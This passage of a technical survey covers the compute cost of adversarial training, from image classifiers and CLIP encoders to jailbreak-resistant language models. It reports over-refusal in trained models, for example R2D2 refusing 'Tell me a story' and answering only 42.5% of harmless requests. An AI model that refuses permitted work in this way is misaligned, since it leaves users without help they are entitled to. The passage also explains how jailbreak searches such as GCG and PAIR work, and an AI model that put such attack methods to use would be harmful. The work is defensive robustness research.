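| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 |

SAFT reduced peak memory by 15% but took the same time per step as training all the weights, because the program still computes every gradient and then discards most of them. The epoch that selects the weights makes its total time slightly longer, about 4.96 hours compared with 4.86. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves neither time nor FLOPs. The memory saving grows with model size. They calculate that it reaches 4.5 GiB for ViT-H, a much larger transformer, when training with the Adam optimizer, which stores two averages per weight.

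LoRA was 46% slower per step than training all the weights, probably because every pass of the attack also goes through the added matrices. A program could avoid most of this extra computation by adding *BA* to *W* before the attack starts.

Robustness depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training a random 5% gave 11.92% accuracy under PGD-20, and choosing the weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.36%, compared with 44.41% for SAFT. LoRA did worst on Tiny-ImageNet, where it reached 4.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 14.34% for SAFT and 14.92% for full fine-tuning. SAFT had a small lead over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but it was 2 to 3 points less robust on the two other transformers that Wang and colleagues tested.

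Even full fine-tuning left ViT-B less robust than a much smaller network trained from scratch. Pan and Yao's benchmark used the same three datasets, radius and final attack, so its figures for PGD training with weight averaging give a rough comparison.

| Dataset | ViT-B fine-tuned, clean | ViT-B fine-tuned, AutoAttack | ResNet-18 from scratch, clean | ResNet-18 from scratch, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
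| CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 41.16% | 82.36% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.14% | 22.58% | 57.62% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82% | 14.92% | 48.07% | 19.77% |

The transformer had higher clean accuracy because of pre-training, but it was 4 to 9 points less robust. Differences in architecture and training settings may explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning ViT-B on CIFAR-10 took 4.9 hours, while training the ResNet-18 took less than 2, though the hardware may have differed. A short schedule on a large pretrained network can need more compute than a long one on a small network.

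### Robust CLIP encoders

Fine-tuning makes most sense when the original training is far too large to repeat with attacks. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million images and their captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a sentence. Matching pictures and sentences get embeddings that are close together. In zero-shot classification, which needs no further training, a program compares a picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Many models that answer questions about images also use CLIP's image encoder.

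TeCoA, a method from Mao and colleagues, adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet. The attack and the training both use the ordinary classification loss, where each class's score is the cosine similarity between the image embedding φ(*x*) and the embedding of that class's sentence.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only against the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. The cosine also ignores the length of the embedding, although models such as LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model, make use of it. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or sentences. It keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gives for the clean image:

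$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

If this loss is small, the new encoder also gives clean images nearly the same embeddings as the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of any sentence then changes little. Other models can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

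Both methods took two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this used about 0.2% of the compute for CLIP's original training, which made 32 passes over the 400 million images. Using a multiplier of 7.7 instead of the 11 given by the K + 1 rule lowers the estimate to about 0.15%. FARE also needs one forward pass through the original encoder for each image, which adds about 4% to a training step.

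They then put each encoder into LLaVA. The table gives the average score over two image-captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.

| Image encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
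| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE trained at 2/255 lost 5 points on clean images, while TeCoA lost almost 15. In one demonstration, an altered photograph of a busy street caused LLaVA with the original encoder to output an instruction to visit a web link. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA described the street. The fine-tuning leaves the language model unchanged, so it does not protect against attacks in the text of a prompt.

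In zero-shot classification, FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mainly in clean accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over 15 datasets, was 37.6% for TeCoA, 37.2% for FARE and 2.7% for the original CLIP. TeCoA's robust accuracy was 10 points higher than FARE's on ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA trains on, and FARE's was 5.5 points higher on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method averaged 43.9%.

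Many CLIP experiments use less compute and a much smaller radius. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), TeCoA trained on ImageNet with a two-step attack at 1/255 (a multiplier of 2.3) averaged 56.1% clean accuracy and 38.6% under attack over 15 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses the same short attack but replaces ImageNet with images and captions from the web, as in CLIP's original training. Its models averaged 35.6% accuracy under attacks at 1/255, and 38.4% with added regularization of the embeddings and outputs of attacked images. These results provide little evidence of robustness at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, and *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, reports that TeCoA's robustness is limited at larger radii.

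## Dividing a fixed compute budget

Compute in adversarial training goes into three things: the size of the network, the number of images it processes, and the number of attack steps on each image. For a network with *N* weights that processes *D* images (counting repeats) with K-step PGD, the total is roughly

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx c\,N\,D\,(2K+3)$$

where *c* is the number of operations that a forward pass needs per weight. For Wide ResNets on CIFAR images it is about 290, because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image.

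Cutting K from 10 to 2 lowers the last factor from 23 to 7, so the same compute allows 3.3 times as much *N* × *D*. A developer could train a network 3.3 times as large, use 3.3 times as many images, or increase both by a factor of 1.8. With TRADES, whose loss adds four forward passes to every training step, *N* × *D* can increase by a factor of 2.5. The change is worthwhile if the larger network and extra data add more robustness than the weaker attack loses. Researchers have measured the robustness gained in detail, but the robustness lost only in a few small experiments.

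### Network size against data

Bartoldson and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, for a total of 233 combinations of network and dataset. Nearly every image appeared only once, so *D* measures the amount of new data rather than repeated passes. They made the images with seven generators and measured the quality of each by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 if they match. The FIDs ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst.

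The formula they fitted, with its constants filled in, is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E$$

$$B=9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E=0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

*L* is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step attack. The first term is the loss due to the network being too small, and the second is the loss due to too little data. *E* is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Poorer images raise *E* and lower *B*, so the final loss is higher and adding more images helps less. A second fit converts loss to accuracy, with a 0.01 drop in loss corresponding to a gain of about 0.75 percentage points in robust accuracy.

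Since every run used ten-step TRADES, the compute is 7,822 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the network size and *D* is the number of images. A fixed budget therefore sets the product *N* × *D*. Under that constraint, the *N* that minimizes the loss grows as FLOPs to the power 0.48, and the best *D* grows as FLOPs to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.0 times as large and is trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

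As an example, the table splits a budget of 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in three ways. The previous CIFAR-10 record holder used about this much compute, with 267 million weights and 100 million images. With images from the best generator, *B* is about 7.5 and *E* about 0.56.

| Weights | Images | Loss from network size | Loss from data | Total loss | Predicted accuracy, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
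| 93 million | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 47 million | 574 million | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.730 | 71.0% |

The middle row is the optimum, but the other two are less than half a point worse. It is therefore sensible to train a network smaller than the optimum, because it also takes less compute per prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size and adding enough data to keep the same loss increases training compute by only about 10%.

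The powers 0.48 and 0.52 depend on good data. A simpler method, picking the best combination at each compute level directly from the training curves, gave 0.56 and 0.43 for a good generator and 0.73 and 0.27 for the worst one. When the synthetic images are poor, extra compute is better spent on the network.

### Tests of the law

With the compute used for the previous record, the unrounded constants give an optimal network size of 79 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of that size, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 267-million-weight network. Larger networks trained with the same compute did worse. The new runs also used up to 300 million distinct synthetic images, while earlier work used at most 50 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The additional distinct images may explain why the gain was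 about twice that predicted from the table.

Their most robust network, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, had 366 million weights and processed 500 million images in training. That took about seven times the compute of the 79-million-weight run. The formula predicts a gain of 2.5 points over the smaller run, and the measured gain was 2.1. Its predictions for each run's accuracy are about a point too low after the usual gap between PGD and AutoAttack is subtracted, perhaps because both runs used seven synthetic images for every real one.

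The law is less reliable for networks under 100 million weights, which underfitted when trained on large, high-quality datasets. The fit excludes those runs, but including them changed the constants only slightly. Nobody has checked whether the same exponents hold for other architectures or for ImageNet.

### Choosing the number of attack steps

All of these runs used ten attack steps, so the law does not give the best K. If its constants stay the same for shorter attacks, it can still be used to estimate what the compute for those steps could achieve elsewhere. The table shows the effect of shortening the TRADES attack at a fixed budget of 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and using the saved compute for a larger network and more data in the best proportion.

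| Attack steps K | Forward passes per training step | *N* × *D* compared with K = 10 | Accuracy gained from the extra *N* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 21 | 1.3 | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 17 | 1.6 | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 13 | 2.1 | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 11 | 2.5 | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.5 points |

The last column is also the most robustness that the weaker attack can lose before the exchange stops being worthwhile. In the comparison by Wang and Zhang, going from seven steps to two lowered robustness under PGD-100 by one point, and the last column gives 0.9 points for that change. This suggests that the two choices are about equally good, but the evidence is thin because the comparison covers only one pair of networks, trained with plain PGD on the original CIFAR-10 images.

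Wang and Zhang took their result as a sign that robustness comes more from small gradients than from fitting many strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average squared length of the pixel gradient was 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. If training with a short attack shrinks the gradients nearly as much as training with a long one, the extra steps add little robustness.

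Using more than ten attack steps looks like a poor use of compute. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 10 to 40 steps, where each step was a sixth of the radius long, and its robustness hardly changed. Under the scaling law, going from 10 to 20 steps at the same budget would lose about 0.8 points because *N* × *D* would have to shrink.

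Small runs gain more from shortening the attack, because a larger network and more data help them more. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, moving from ten attack steps to two would add about 2.3 points. This estimate is rough, since the best network at that scale has only about 7 million weights, a size at which the law fits poorly. A smaller radius also favours short attacks, which is one reason that two or three steps suffice in the ImageNet recipes at 4/255.

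The exchange also depends on having new images to train on with the saved compute. On the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, raising *D* means repeating images, and long schedules then lead to robust overfitting. Without more data, the developer can use the saved compute only to enlarge the network.

### How far compute alone goes

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, did vary the number of attack steps. They trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps, and also varied the network size, the loss, the activation function, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic images. They divided the runs into 19 ranges of compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

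$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Under this formula, using ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 58% to 59.4%. But electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a larger gain, about 3 points from ten times the compute at 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The difference probably comes from the data. The 320 runs used at most a million synthetic images, so much of their extra compute went into repeated passes and longer attacks, while Bartoldson and colleagues added new images as they added compute. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that accuracy grew faster with compute when training included synthetic data.

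They also trained a model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from a run's settings. It relied most on synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of weights, and less on the number of attack steps. This fits the view that using fewer steps is a good way to save compute, but the ranking depends on which values the experiments included and doesn't measure how much accuracy each step adds.

A more basic weakness is that their network with 266 million weights reached 59.92%, while the published result for the same recipe was 63.58%. Careful checks of the code did not close this gap of 3.7 points, which is larger than the roughly 2.7 points that their formula gives for a hundredfold increase in compute. They also ran each setting only once, on one dataset.

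Both studies conclude that more compute will not solve the problem by itself. Bartoldson and colleagues put a number on it, estimating that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs. Several assumptions go into that figure:

- The developer has unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality (FID 0). With images from the best existing generator, the formula levels off at about 84% accuracy, however much compute goes in.
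- The fitted curves continue to hold for almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.
- Training methods and architectures do not improve, and the attack keeps its ten steps.

The formula also levels off at about 90% with perfect images, so 10³⁰ FLOPs is where the curve comes within about one percentage point of that limit. The result is better read as a sign that current methods are far too slow than as a forecast.

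The human accuracy of 90.46% is an estimate. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network, and the average assumes that people would correctly classify all the images the network got right. Some attacked images no longer matched their labels. For example, an image of a horse could be changed to look convincingly like a dog. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, and excluding them raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

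Invalid images also matter when choosing K. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, still labelled "horse". At a radius of 8/255, some of the compute used for stronger training attacks may therefore produce mislabelled examples.

### A scaling law for text classifiers

Scaling looks more favourable for text, though the evidence is limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public results from adversarial training of classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes. The compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew with model size *N* as *N* to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much compute for adversarial training, while the compute for its original training would increase by more than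 that.

The exponent measures the compute needed to reach a fixed target, whereas the CIFAR-10 laws measure the accuracy reached with a given amount of compute, so the two are not directly comparable. Canale also warns that the training recipe varied with model size and that the result covers one measure of one risk. Attackers can use more compute too, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many attacks then succeed more often, so experiments that hold the attacker's compute fixed support only limited conclusions.

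### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

The number of attack steps can vary during training. Early on, the network is easy to fool and changes quickly, so a long attack may be wasted.

Wang and colleagues replaced the ten-step attack with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 training epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained on the ten-step attack throughout, and the change saves 13% of the compute by operation count.

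They then built a method that controls the strength of the attack on each image. It uses a measure of how close an attack is to finished:

$$c(\delta)=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\delta^{\top}g$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image, and δ is the current perturbation. The measure is zero if every colour value has moved by the full radius in the direction of its gradient, or if the gradient is zero. Suppose the radius is 8 and one colour value has a gradient of 0.5. If the attack has raised the value by 8, it contributes nothing to the measure. If the attack has raised it by 4, it contributes 2, and if the attack has lowered it by 8, it contributes 8.

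The program stops attacking an image once this measure falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily, reaching zero at epoch 100, so the last 20 epochs use the full ten-step attack. Computing the measure needs no extra passes because the attack already computes *g*.

The table compares this method with ordinary PGD training and with an earlier curriculum method that raises the number of steps over time, all on a Wide ResNet. The C&W attack uses the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest other score.

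| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Rising step count | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Falling threshold | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The threshold method gained 2.9 points under PGD-20 but only 0.5 under C&W, and there are no AutoAttack results. Its compute savings are also limited because, as published, it computes gradients for the whole minibatch until the last image is finished. Saving more would require removing finished images from the batch. Wang and colleagues aimed to improve robustness, not speed.

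Friendly Adversarial Training (2020) uses a simpler stopping rule. It ends the attack on an image at or shortly after the step at which the network first misclassifies it. Early in training this takes a step or two, and the attacks lengthen automatically as the network becomes harder to fool.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, set the schedule in advance. At epoch *t* of *T*, the attack has

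$$K_t=K_{\min}+(K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}$$

steps, each of length τ/*K*ₜ, where τ is a constant. Early attacks therefore take a few long steps and later ones take many short steps. If K rises from 2 to 10, the average is 6, and a training step takes 15 forward passes on average instead of 23, which saves 35%.

Ye and colleagues report robustness similar to or better than that of traditional methods in a third to a half of the time. The schedule cannot save that much if its longest attack has as many steps as the attack it replaces, because the average attack is then at least about half as long and the weight update takes as much compute as before. The extra savings probably come from comparing with a longer PGD attack or from other differences in the training runs.

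In their theory, the best schedule minimizes the final adversarial loss plus γ times the total number of attack steps, where γ is the reduction in loss needed to justify one more step. Finding this schedule is an optimal control problem, like the one behind YOPO, and the same maximum principle gives a condition for checking whether a schedule is close to optimal. The theory holds the network size and the amount of data fixed, so it covers only part of how to divide the compute budget.

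Plots of the loss around an image support increasing the number of attack steps during training. At epoch 10, a two-step attack no longer found a strong perturbation, but Amata's attack, which used more steps by then, still did. Ye and colleagues also combined their schedule with YOPO, Free training, single-step training and ATTA, and report further reductions in time.

### A stronger attack for the same compute

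A schedule decides how many steps each attack gets. Hou and colleagues ask how to make the attack as strong as possible once its compute is fixed. The usual answer is to stop early, running every layer of the network for *S* steps and then no more. They allow a finer choice, in which the program decides separately for each layer and each step whether to compute the layer again or reuse its stored activations:

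$$\max_{m}\ L\big(x_{T+1}(m),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{\Lambda}C_{t,l}\,m_{t,l}\le C_{\text{total}}$$

Here *m* is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each of *T* steps and a column for each of Λ layers. A 1 means the program computes the layer at that step, which takes *C*ₜ,ₗ operations. After the last step, *t* = *T*, the attacked image is *x*ₜ₊₁. Stopping early corresponds to a table with ones in the first *S* rows and zeros below, so the best table is at least as good as the best early stop.

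There is reason to expect a real gain because successive attack steps repeat much of the same work. On a ResNet-18, the activations changed less with each step, at a rate that differed between layers. The changes were also much smaller in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one, which helps because those are the networks that adversarial training attacks.

Finding the best table is impractical because ten steps on 18 layers allow 2¹⁸⁰ possibilities, and checking each one means running the attack. Hou and colleagues instead use a rule based on how much the activations have changed, an idea borrowed from spiking neural networks, whose units transmit a signal only after a large enough change. Reusing activations breaks the normal backward pass, so they also use a substitute for the missing gradient. They prove that the best table beats early stopping, but not that their rule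 finds a table that does.

The method is better suited to long attacks than to the short ones now preferred for training. A two-step attack can reuse activations only once, early on, when they are still changing a lot. In training, each weight update also makes the stored values out of date. Robustness tests run 20 to 100 steps on fixed weights, so they repeat much more computation that the method could avoid.

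## Cheaper attacks for training language models

Adversarial training of a language model usually aims to stop jailbreaks. A program searches for a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of the current model, and the next weight update trains the model to refuse that prompt. Developers do this as fine-tuning, with a few hundred or a few thousand updates. The search takes most of the compute, because a standard search on one prompt needs thousands of times as many passes as PGD-10 on an image. The methods that reduce this compute all shorten or replace the search.

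### Why attacks on text need so much compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel's colour value from 120 to 122, but it can't move "cat" a small step along the gradient, because no token lies there. The attack can only use the gradient to choose promising replacements, which it then has to test.

The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which alters a string of tokens attached to the prompt. At its usual settings, each step takes one forward and one backward pass for the gradient and 512 forward passes to score candidate strings. The backward pass counts as one unit, as in image attacks. Researchers usually run 500 steps when they test a model, which gives

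$$500\times(512+1+1)=257{,}000$$

forward passes per prompt. PGD-10 takes 20 per image.

Each pass also takes longer. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to attack one prompt on a model with 7 billion weights. At 30% of the GPU's peak speed, the rate that Sevilla and colleagues suggest for language models, 20 minutes is about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Attacking 17 prompts would take about as much compute as 105 epochs of ten-step TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10.

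The search takes even more compute on larger models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute that attacks use against Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Going from 0.5 billion weights to 7 billion multiplied the compute by 19.8 for GCG but by only 2.7 for JailBroken, a much lighter attack.

How much an attack multiplies training compute depends on what else is in the batch. For each harmful prompt, training usually combines two losses, one that makes a refusal more likely and one that makes the harmful answer less likely, which together take six units. Developers also mix in ordinary conversations so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. With seven of these per harmful prompt, at three units each, a training step without an attack takes 27 units per harmful prompt. An attack that takes *A* units multiplies this by (*A* + 27)/27.

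| Attack on each harmful prompt | Units | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 257,000 | about 9,500 |
| GCG, 5 steps | 2,570 | 96 |
| PGD on token embeddings, 10 steps | 20 | 1.7 |
| PGD on token embeddings, 1 step | 2 | 1.1 |

The count treats all texts as equally long.

### A pool of attack prompts

R2D2, the training method in *HarmBench*, uses five GCG steps per prompt instead of 500. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time, much as ATTA does with stored image perturbations.

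1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the current weights, and put the improved prompts back.
3. Update the weights using the two losses on the attacked prompts and an ordinary loss on normal conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts.

Training samples each prompt about once every 22 updates and replaces it after about 250, so a prompt gets around 55 GCG steps. That is about a ninth as many as in a full attack, but they are spread over many versions of the model. Storing 180 prompts takes almost no memory, unlike storing a perturbation for every image.

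*HarmBench* applied R2D2 to the open model Mistral 7B in 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had the usual safety training. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10, the model got 6.0 and a comparable Mistral model got 6.5.

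The R2D2 model lost more usefulness than its MT-Bench score showed. In later tests, it answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful training prompts were also short commands, yet it answered harmful requests that began with "Could you please".

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this to train models without searching for text at all. Their method, CAT, adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token *i* in a harmful prompt *x* and solves

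$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

where *E*(*x*) is the list of embeddings and ŷ is a particular harmful answer. This is a targeted attack, since it pushes the model towards one chosen answer. The radius ε is a small fraction of the average length of an embedding. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes.

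Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes per attacked prompt for R2D2 and 20 for CAT, a ratio of 128.5. Over the whole run, the counts are 165.6 million and 234,000. Their headline 299-fold reduction comes from CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations and attacks every prompt in the batch.

These totals probably overstate the computational saving. Xhonneux and colleagues took R2D2's settings from its public code, which gave 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each. The *HarmBench* paper gives 500 updates with eight prompts each, or only about 10 million passes. If GCG's 20 minutes per prompt cover 500 steps, R2D2's 128 GPU-hours would allow 192,000 GCG steps, which is between the 20,000 implied by the paper's settings and the 320,000 implied by the code.

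The gap is much smaller in GPU-hours. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these methods, reports 13 A100-hours for CAT and 128 for R2D2 on a 7-billion-weight model. The gap shrinks because GCG's passes are short and need almost no gradients, so a GPU can run hundreds of them together, and because CAT spends much of its time on ordinary conversations.

The robustness results cover five open models. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after training with CAT.

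| Model | Weights | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 billion | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.28 → 5.51 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.27 → 6.04 |

GCG became much less effective on every model, but PAIR still broke Mistral on most requests. Usefulness fell on all five models, by up to 1.8 points on MT-Bench. Phi-3-Mini also answered only 65% of harmless requests after CAT, down from 97.5%. After CAPO, it still answered 90%, and the success rate of both attacks fell to 0%.

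Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with a single attack step, which reduces the attack to two passes. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten-step CAPO, but the losses on the usefulness tests were slightly larger. The run used CAPO without ordinary conversations, so the weight update took the equivalent of roughly six passes and the attack added about a third to that. With seven ordinary conversations per harmful prompt, the attack would add only about 7%. The result comes from one small model and one test attack, and single-step training on images often seemed to work until stronger tests showed otherwise.

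### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the model's hidden layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations of the prompt's tokens at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate perturbation radius for each layer, and train the model to refuse despite the perturbations. They expected hidden layers to represent harmful behaviour more abstractly than words do, so that training there would remove more of it.

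An attack on a middle layer leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged, so in principle each attack step can skip those layers. YOPO instead runs most of its steps through only the first layer. Sheshadri and colleagues combined hidden perturbations with embedding perturbations, which do have to pass through the whole model. By their count, this takes nine times as many passes as refusal training without attacks, with or without the hidden perturbations, while R2D2 takes 6,558 times as many. Their method therefore needs more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but they measured only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

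On Llama 3 8B, the combined method reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, while refusal training alone reduced it to 3.9%. The combined method also reduced PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 3.3%, while refusal training alone raised it to 14.3%. The model trained with the combined method lost 2.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and still answered nearly all harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak it with handwritten prompts.

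The method seems hard to tune. *MixAT* reports on two versions of Zephyr-7B trained with the public code. One kept its general knowledge, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. The other was more robust, but its MMLU score dropped from 56.2% to 22.9%. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the released model and on 67.5% against the copy retrained for *MixAT*.

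### Training on short attack strings

Developers who want to train on real text can shorten the string that GCG searches over. The number of passes stays the same, but each pass is shorter. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that short strings are enough. If *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ and *M*ₜₑₛₜ are the lengths of the strings in training and in the later attack, its bound on the model's error contains the term

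$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

where *N* is the length of the original prompt. The term stays constant if the training length grows with the square root of the attack length, so defending against 100 tokens would need some multiple of 10 tokens, not of 100. The proof covers a simplified model with linear attention that solves regression problems, so its relevance to real language models rests on experiments.

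The experiments covered five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, trained on strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with strings of up to 120. Success rates for GCG attacks correlated with the predicted ratio at above 0.7 for all five models. For other suffix attacks, the relationship held for only some models. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token strings cut the success rate of every suffix attack tested by at least 30%.

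Adversarially training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. That is roughly 9 hours plus 14 minutes per token, so shortening the suffix can at best cut the time of the 50-token run by about half. PAIR, an attack that uses no suffix, succeeded on 84% of requests before training and 42% after training with 20-token suffixes.

### Mixing paraphrases with embedding perturbations

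*MixAT* uses paraphrases of the harmful prompts, which another language model writes for less than a dollar per training run. In about half of the training batches, it perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase instead of those of the original prompt. This perturbation takes as little compute as CAT's, but it starts from text that is already a working attack.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The second-to-last column shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack. The last column shows the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

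| Training | GPU-hours | Estimated price | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | $192 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 13.3 (A100) | $20 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 5.7 (A100) | $9 | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 8.0 (A100) | $11 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 16.0 (H200) | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

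Training on both paraphrases and embedding perturbations, as MixAT does, gave broad protection, while training on either alone did not. MixAT also worked on larger models. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests after MixAT and on 82.5% after CAT. Training cost about $53 for MixAT and $113 for CAT.

MixAT uses less compute than CAT only because it trains for fewer steps, 300 instead of 760. On the same two A100s, a MixAT step took 48 seconds and a CAT step took 32.

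Real GCG attacks take a lot of compute even when used sparingly. Using them for 10% of the training samples, with 100 steps instead of 500, made training take 7.7 times as long on the same GPU. It halved the success rate in the second-to-last row, but the model then refused more harmless requests. Generating all the attacks in advance on the model before adversarial training, as ensemble adversarial training does for images, made training much less effective, roughly doubling the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded on both Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B.

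### Attacking a sub-network

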